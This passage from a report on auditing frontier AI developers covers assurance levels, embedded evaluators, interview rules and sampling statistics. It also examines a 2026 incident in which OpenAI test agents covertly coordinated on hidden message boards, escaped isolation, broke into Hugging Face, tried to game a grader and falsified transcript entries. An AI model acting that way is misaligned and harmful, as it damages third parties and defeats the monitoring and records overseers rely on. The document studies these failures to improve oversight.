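| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of tests | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
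| AAL-3, high | Years | All weights and training data; any process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

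They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. In the near term, they want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2, such as those whose systems came within three months of the best in the past year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-4 audits might eventually verify an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would take the other's word. Higher levels also require auditors to be more independent, and from AAL-3 up someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

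A high level doesn't mean a company is safe, since an AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that its safeguards are poor. The levels are also a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether audits at each level find the problems they should.

A level also does not guarantee that the auditor can settle a particular claim. For example, an AAL-2 auditor would see only a sample of model M's fine-tuning data, which would not be enough to support the claim about benchmark B. A developer should therefore agree on access for each claim separately and use the levels to describe what was agreed.

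### Protecting the developer's secrets

An auditor can work at the developer's offices on the developer's computers, so that no weights or data leave the building. Nuclear inspectors already work this way, and Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 of them, from about 80 countries. On-site work is flexible, but it is slow and expensive, and the developer can easily watch the auditor.

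A secure computing environment can give similar access remotely. The auditor submits a program, the developer's servers run it on the real model, and the auditor receives only the results. The auditor can first write and debug the program on a mock model with mock data. Releasing a small subset of the weights may be harmless, but certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model. Someone therefore has to decide which results to release, and the auditor needs a way to challenge a refusal.

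Privacy-enhancing techniques aim to protect the developer and the auditor without requiring either to trust the other. In one design, the auditor's test runs on the developer's model inside a protected part of a processor, where theauditor can't read the model and the developer can't read the test. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 processors. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials used only small systems that were not in production. For a large audit, on-site work and secure remote environments are therefore the practical options today. The newer techniques are better suited to a narrow question, such as whether a dataset contains a given paragraph.

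The audit environment should hide the model's weights from the auditor and the auditor's secrets, such as its test questions, from the developer.

People with access to sensitive material can leak it even when computer security protects it. Confidentiality agreements reduce this risk, and so do "clean teams", a practice from company mergers. Only a few people see the material, and they take no part in decisions where having seen it would create a conflict of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire those employees.

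### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months but belongs to another organisation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator could test earlier checkpoints and see whether the company's monitors cover all its internal uses of a model. Apollo was seeking this kind of work, but its argument fits what is publicly known about the breach, which began during internal testing.

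In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo; METR and Transluce, non-profits that evaluate AI models; and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings.

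Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-level". For six weeks, Transluce's staff may use a handful of models and read selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety documents. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each person and may request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a board committee will receive the full findings. This publication limit is a serious gap, since access to unreleased models is one of the main reasons to embed an auditor.

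*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a four-month pilot in which Apollo has six people inside OpenAI. They will see selected checkpoints, training data and monitoring records. In length and access, Apollo's pilot is closer to AAL-2, while Transluce's is between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that OpenAI has not kept its chief executive's promise, but welcomes the pilots because no one forced OpenAI to run them.

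Working inside a company also makes it harder for an auditor to stay independent. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing, equipment and workspace. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

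Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, questions the independence of the Forum's members, noting that many of them depend on the same group of charitable funders and that people move between them and the AI companies. Evaluators with similar backgrounds may overlook the same things, which is a reason to include some without these ties, although the ties don't show that any finding is wrong.

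The companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), the measures under discussion include having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The bar is reasonable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, none of them could compare companies' practices at first hand. Employees who watch evaluators may learn the tests, and their presence may make colleagues speak less freely.

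Outside auditors can choose their own questions and withdraw more easily than an embedded team can, though a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to please its client. Outside auditors are a better choice for claims that can be checked with queries or published data, such as a claim that a hiring tool is fair. Checking claims about training or internal use requires someone with access to the company's systems. A developer can use both kinds of auditor, and the outside auditor can then repeat some of the embedded team's tests on the released model.

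### Talking to staff

Auditors need to talk to employees because files don't answer every question. A dispute at OpenAI shows how risky this can be for them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers who allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

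*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, then gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he got no further details. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

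On 9 October OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the breach was.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone whose job is to talk to an investigator can still break a rule about what to send. To judge between them, an independent person would need the rule in force at the time, the messages, and evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same. Either way, employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with an evaluator may now say less to the next one. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals has already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

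The November pilots restrict how evaluators can use their conversations with employees. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents a mistaken remark from becoming a published finding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over unwelcome testimony. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

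A developer can reduce the risk to its staff by agreeing on written rules with the auditor before the first interview. The rules should state which subjects and documents employees may discuss, which channel they should use, and whom to ask when they are unsure. The auditor should choose the interviewees and be able to speak to them without a manager present. The developer should promise not to punish anyone who follows the rules, and let employees take complaints directly to the board committee. It should also keep the messages so that later disputes don't depend on memory.

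## Carrying out the audit and reporting the result

Much of the procedure for auditing AI goes back to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), in which Raji, Smart and colleagues adapted internal auditing from industries such as aerospace and finance. Their audit team agrees on a scope, maps the system and the people responsible for it, collects documents, runs tests, weighs the risks and writes a report. They designed these stages for a company checking its own product before release, but an outside auditor with access can work in much the same order.

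### Auditing the bank's prompts

Suppose that after the mortgage complaint, the bank adopts a rule that nobody may install a new prompt until the risk committee has approved that exact version. A year later its log lists 1,240 prompt changes across all its assistants, and the bank claims that every one of them followed the rule. An auditor could check this claim as follows:

1. Agree on the scope and criteria in writing. The agreement should cover the assistants and months under audit, the version of the rule, and what counts as an exception. It should also fix the sample size and what the bank may remove from the report, since both are harder to negotiate after the auditor has found something.
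2. Test whether the log is complete. The auditor can compare the number of entries with the hosting team's own count, and look for assistants or weeks with suspiciously few changes.
3. Trace samples in both directions. The auditor picks log entries at random and looks for an earlier approval with the same prompt hash. Then the auditor picks prompts at random from the hosting team's daily copies of the live system and looks for their log entries. The first search finds changes that nobody approved, and the second finds changes that nobody logged.
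4. Repeat selected work, for example by rerunning the safety tests on a few prompts and comparing the scores with those the committee saw.
5. Interview staff separately. An engineer who walks through last Friday's change will reveal more than one who is asked whether the team follows the rule. The auditor then checks the answers against the log.
6. Report every exception and every limit. The bank can explain an exception, but the explanation belongs next to the exception in the report and doesn't remove it.
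7. Follow up. After the bank has corrected a fault, the auditor draws a new sample from later changes instead of taking the bank's word.

### How many items to check

If a share *p* of the changes broke the rule, the chance that a random sample of *n* changes contains no exception is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 5% of the changes broke the rule (*p* = 0.05), the chance of drawing 59 clean ones (*n* = 59) would be 0.0485, and it would be lower if more than 5% did. An auditor who finds no exceptions in a sample of 59 can therefore reject an exception rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, because the chance is then just over 5%.

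If the auditor is willing to accept one exception, the relevant chance is that of finding one or none:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> + *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>

At *p* = 0.05 this first drops below 5% when *n* is 93.

The auditor should choose between these plans before looking at any files. An auditor who plans for 59 items, finds one exception and then adds 34 more has tested 93 items, as in the second plan, but has given the bank two chances to pass. If 5% of the changes broke the rule, the bank would then pass about 7.5% of the time. The larger plan is fairer to a careful bank. If only 1% of its changes broke the rule, it would pass the 59-item test 55% of the time and the 93-item test 76% of the time.

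Neither plan can establish that every change followed the rule. Five percent of 1,240 is 62 changes, so a sample of 59 could be clean even if dozens of changes broke the rule. Even rejecting a violation rate of 1% takes 299 clean items. To check every change, a program should compare all 1,240 entries with the approvals. Sampling can then be kept for questions that need a person, such as whether the committee had the test results in front of it.

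The arithmetic also depends on three assumptions. Every change must have the same chance of selection, so the list the auditor draws from must be complete. The auditor must also recognise every exception in the sample. If the auditor misses half of them, 59 clean items rule out only an exception rate of 10% or more. Finally, the formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole. When it is a large part, the formula errs on the side of caution by understating the auditor's confidence.

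Hand-picked samples break the first assumption. Suppose 200 of the 1,240 changes had no approval. A random sample of 59 would have less than one chance in 30,000 of missing all 200, but if the bank's staff choose the 59 files, every file could show an approval. Even honest staff may pick the files that are easiest to find, which are probably the best kept. Auditors can hand-pick too, for example by pulling every change someone made after midnight. This is a good way to find faults, but the auditor should report those results separately because they can't be used to estimate the overall rate.

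### The Hugging Face breach and its warnings

In August 2026, outsiders carried out many of these steps at OpenAI after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack a program through a specific flaw. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked that way, so many agents had an impossible task. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

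OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They copied private data and code and gained administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings:

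| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages on the server during training; some reached the internet | An internal team noticed both around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | Responded to an alert, found the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Found the break-in, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
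| 7–8 July | Started a new message board and reached the internet | Had restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | | Read Hugging Face's announcement and asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Responded to an alert, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and went public on 21 July |

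The alert on 27 June is the most troubling entry. The staff who handled it knew about the message board, but OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July its incident-response leaders were not aware of the board's existence or significance. An auditor would want to know what rule the on-call staff applied, whom they told, and who could have overruled them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

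### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits, and published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Six days is less than the weeks that Brundage and colleagues allow for even their lowest assurance level.

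They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI added the last question. The questions were about what happened or why, not whether OpenAI met a policy or standard, so this was an investigation rather than an audit in the strict sense.

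The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI limited the period covered to 26 June–13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the break-in to its own systems on 19 July. The investigators could therefore describe the agents' conduct in detail but not explain why OpenAI had missed the warnings.

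The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and private reasoning. They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. Without the model, the investigators could not rerun an agent with a solvable task to see whether it would still cheat.

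Some of what they reported relies on OpenAI's own statements. For example, OpenAI attested that a switch to a new server on 6 July had erased all the earlier messages. OpenAI also wrote in its own report that it preserved the old server's storage, so a later auditor could ask whether the messages survive there.

OpenAI writes that the agents expected to find solutions to their tasks at Hugging Face, but METR found that they broke in mainly to learn how to fool an automated grader. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task within hours of setting up the message board, but they feared that a grader would reject answers they had not obtained legitimately. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not using such a grader, and the agents could have submitted the answers they had.

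METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the two reports also differ on smaller points. METR mentions two working Hugging Face credentials that an agent found, while OpenAI counts 14. An auditor with both reports would start by examining such differences.

### How wider data changed the findings

The investigators received about 80 transcripts on the first visit and about 200 more later. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in. This is a sensible way to find attackers, but it misses agents that organised the work or only watched, and it does not show how much is missing. The full message board arrived late on the last day. For these reasons, the first draft drew no confident conclusions.

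On the second visit, the team measured how much activity was missing from the transcripts by trying to trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could find the transcript of the agent responsible for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. The second draft included a warning that important events might be missing, and OpenAI invited the team back to see more.

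For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board. The investigators again drew 100 messages at random.

| Result of the trace | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. With one miss in a sample of 100, the missing share is below about 4.7% at 95% confidence. That supports "over 95%", though "well over" is slightly too strong. The transcripts also had gaps. If seven of 100 sampled actions are missing, up to about 13% could be missing overall. METR's estimate that it had "a bit over 90%" of the activity also relies on a separate calculation of how much the agents' restarts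 had erased.

This is the same test as tracing the bank's live prompts back to its log, and it has the same weakness. It can reveal a missing transcript only if a message from the same agent survives. The investigators knew that agents had also communicated elsewhere, though apparently much less. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test can't detect an agent that a company has removed from both. Hugging Face's account offers some independent support, since it and the transcripts both date the end of the agents' access to 13 July.

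The wider data changed the team's account of what had happened as well as its figures. After the second visit, the team was still unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. With nearly all the transcripts, it could follow projects involving hundreds of agents, some of which had risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A word that the team had taken for the name of a project phase turned out to be the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. The team also found that agents had falsified entries in some transcripts.

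If OpenAI had published after the first visit, readers would have had a less complete account and no measure of what was missing. The investigators deserve credit for testing coverage, and OpenAI for responding to the result.

### Using AI to read the evidence

A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long, so three people could not have read even one of the longer ones in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages.

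These agents made mistakes that took some time to catch. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-looking description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

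GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out, and thought that reading the transcripts might encourage it to side with the other agents. Using another developer's model would reduce this risk, but the company would have to share confidential data with that model.

The team tested some of the AI's work against known answers. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so an AI-built program estimated the times from clues such as an agent checking the clock. The team hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and compared them with the program's estimates. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The test was weaker where clues were sparse, and one estimate was about nine hours off.

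Auditors could test how well an AI reader judges behaviour by planting deceptive and innocent passages in the transcripts, much as developers can test human reviewers by planting faults. Auditors could also read a random sample of the passages the AI passed over. If a sample of 59 contains nothing important, the auditor can reject a miss rate of 5% or more. A lower rate could still mean thousands of missed passages in a collection of this size, so the auditor should not conclude that a rare behaviour never occurred.

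The auditor should also keep its own record of the AI's instructions and results. METR describes most of its searches in detail, but its list for the first visit ends with "some other sweeps we no longer recall", which a second team could not repeat.

### Who sets the terms and who pays

Critics of the investigation objected that OpenAI had given the three investigators too little time and too narrow a scope. They also objected to OpenAI's control over the report. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version had contained more than 100. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made edits in response. Critics also compared the arrangement with the US National Transportation Safety Board, which does not need an airline's permission to investigate a crash. Because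 the breach probably triggered no legal duty to report, OpenAI was free to choose its investigators and could decline to invite them next time.

In its defence, METR writes that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. It openly admits that these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its substantive claims. It also points out that OpenAI shared unredacted transcripts while still conducting its own investigation, and calls the exercise "an excellent precedent".

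The defence is convincing about the facts, because the main figures come with a description of the data and a test of its coverage, and several findings embarrass OpenAI. It is less convincing about emphasis, because readers cannot see which sentences the investigators softened.

METR took no fee but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 at list prices. It could spend the credits only on the models, so they gave it less reason to please OpenAI than cash would have. METR depended on OpenAI more in practical ways, since OpenAI supplied the data, the building and the AI that read the evidence, and raised the team's processing limit tenfold between the first visit and the last. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Under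 a strict reading of the operational condition, an investigator should bring its own tools.

A paid audit can still be useful, and an auditor who refuses payment isn't necessarily independent. A fixed fee under a multi-year contract gives some protection, because the auditor can't then lose the next job over one critical report. The best time to agree on the terms is before anything has gone wrong, so that the company can't shape the scope around a particular embarrassment. As a first step, METR has proposed that companies log all incidents of this kind and submit the most serious to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder.

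### What an honest report states

METR has long been careful about what it calls an audit. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, because it lacked the necessary access and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open model, gpt-oss-120b, it stated at the top of the review that OpenAI had the right to review and approve the text. The terms were better in 2026, when OpenAI could remove confidential facts but had no general right of approval.

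METR also found a way to warn readers about removals it could not describe. On the first page of its report, METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR could have changed that statement if OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let METR mention it. For its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo Research secured a similar right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

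The other limits belong in the report too:

| What to state | How METR's report handles it |
|---|---|
| The question and the criteria | Lists the seven questions; there were no criteria |
| The scope, and who set it | Gives the dates and the excluded topics, and notes that OpenAI set the dates |
| How the evidence was chosen | Describes the search behind each set of transcripts |
| What may be missing | Reports the 100-message test and the known gaps |
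| Who or what did the analysis | Admits heavy reliance on AI and gives examples of its errors |
| Money and other ties | Discloses the credits and the wish to keep good relations |
| The company's power over the text | Explains the redactions and the rounds of feedback |
| What happens next | Leaves repairs out of scope |

Few published assessments disclose this much. However, Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR describes only the prompt's main instructions, so outsiders cannot check how clearly the prompt forbade cheating.

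A report on the bank's prompts could be much shorter. If the auditor had found one unapproved change in a random sample of 93, the result might read:

> The bank's claim that every prompt change had prior approval is false. In a random sample of 93 changes, one, made on 9 March, had no prior approval. The auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the prompt changes lacked prior approval. Daily copies of the live prompts showed no unlogged changes, but this check would have missed a prompt that someone installed and removed between copies. The bank paid the auditor a fixed fee and could correct factual errors in the draft report. The auditor did not assess whether the prompts were safe.

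The verdict comes first because a reader who saw only the 95% figure might think the bank had passed. The final sentence stops the bank from advertising its assistants as audited for safety.

Companies often want time to fix a fault before the public hears about it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI made this one of its principles for outside assessors. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that others could exploit, provided the contract sets a deadline after which the auditor may publish anyway. A delay is harder to justify for a missing approval, because disclosing it does not make it more dangerous.

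The auditor should then check whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. OpenAI has promised better isolation, closer monitoring of its agents' reasoning and a central process for handling incidents. Reading the new policy would not show whether the next on-call engineer would act differently from the one on 27 June, so the auditor could test this by secretly setting up a harmless message board in a test environment and timing how long OpenAI takes to stop the run.
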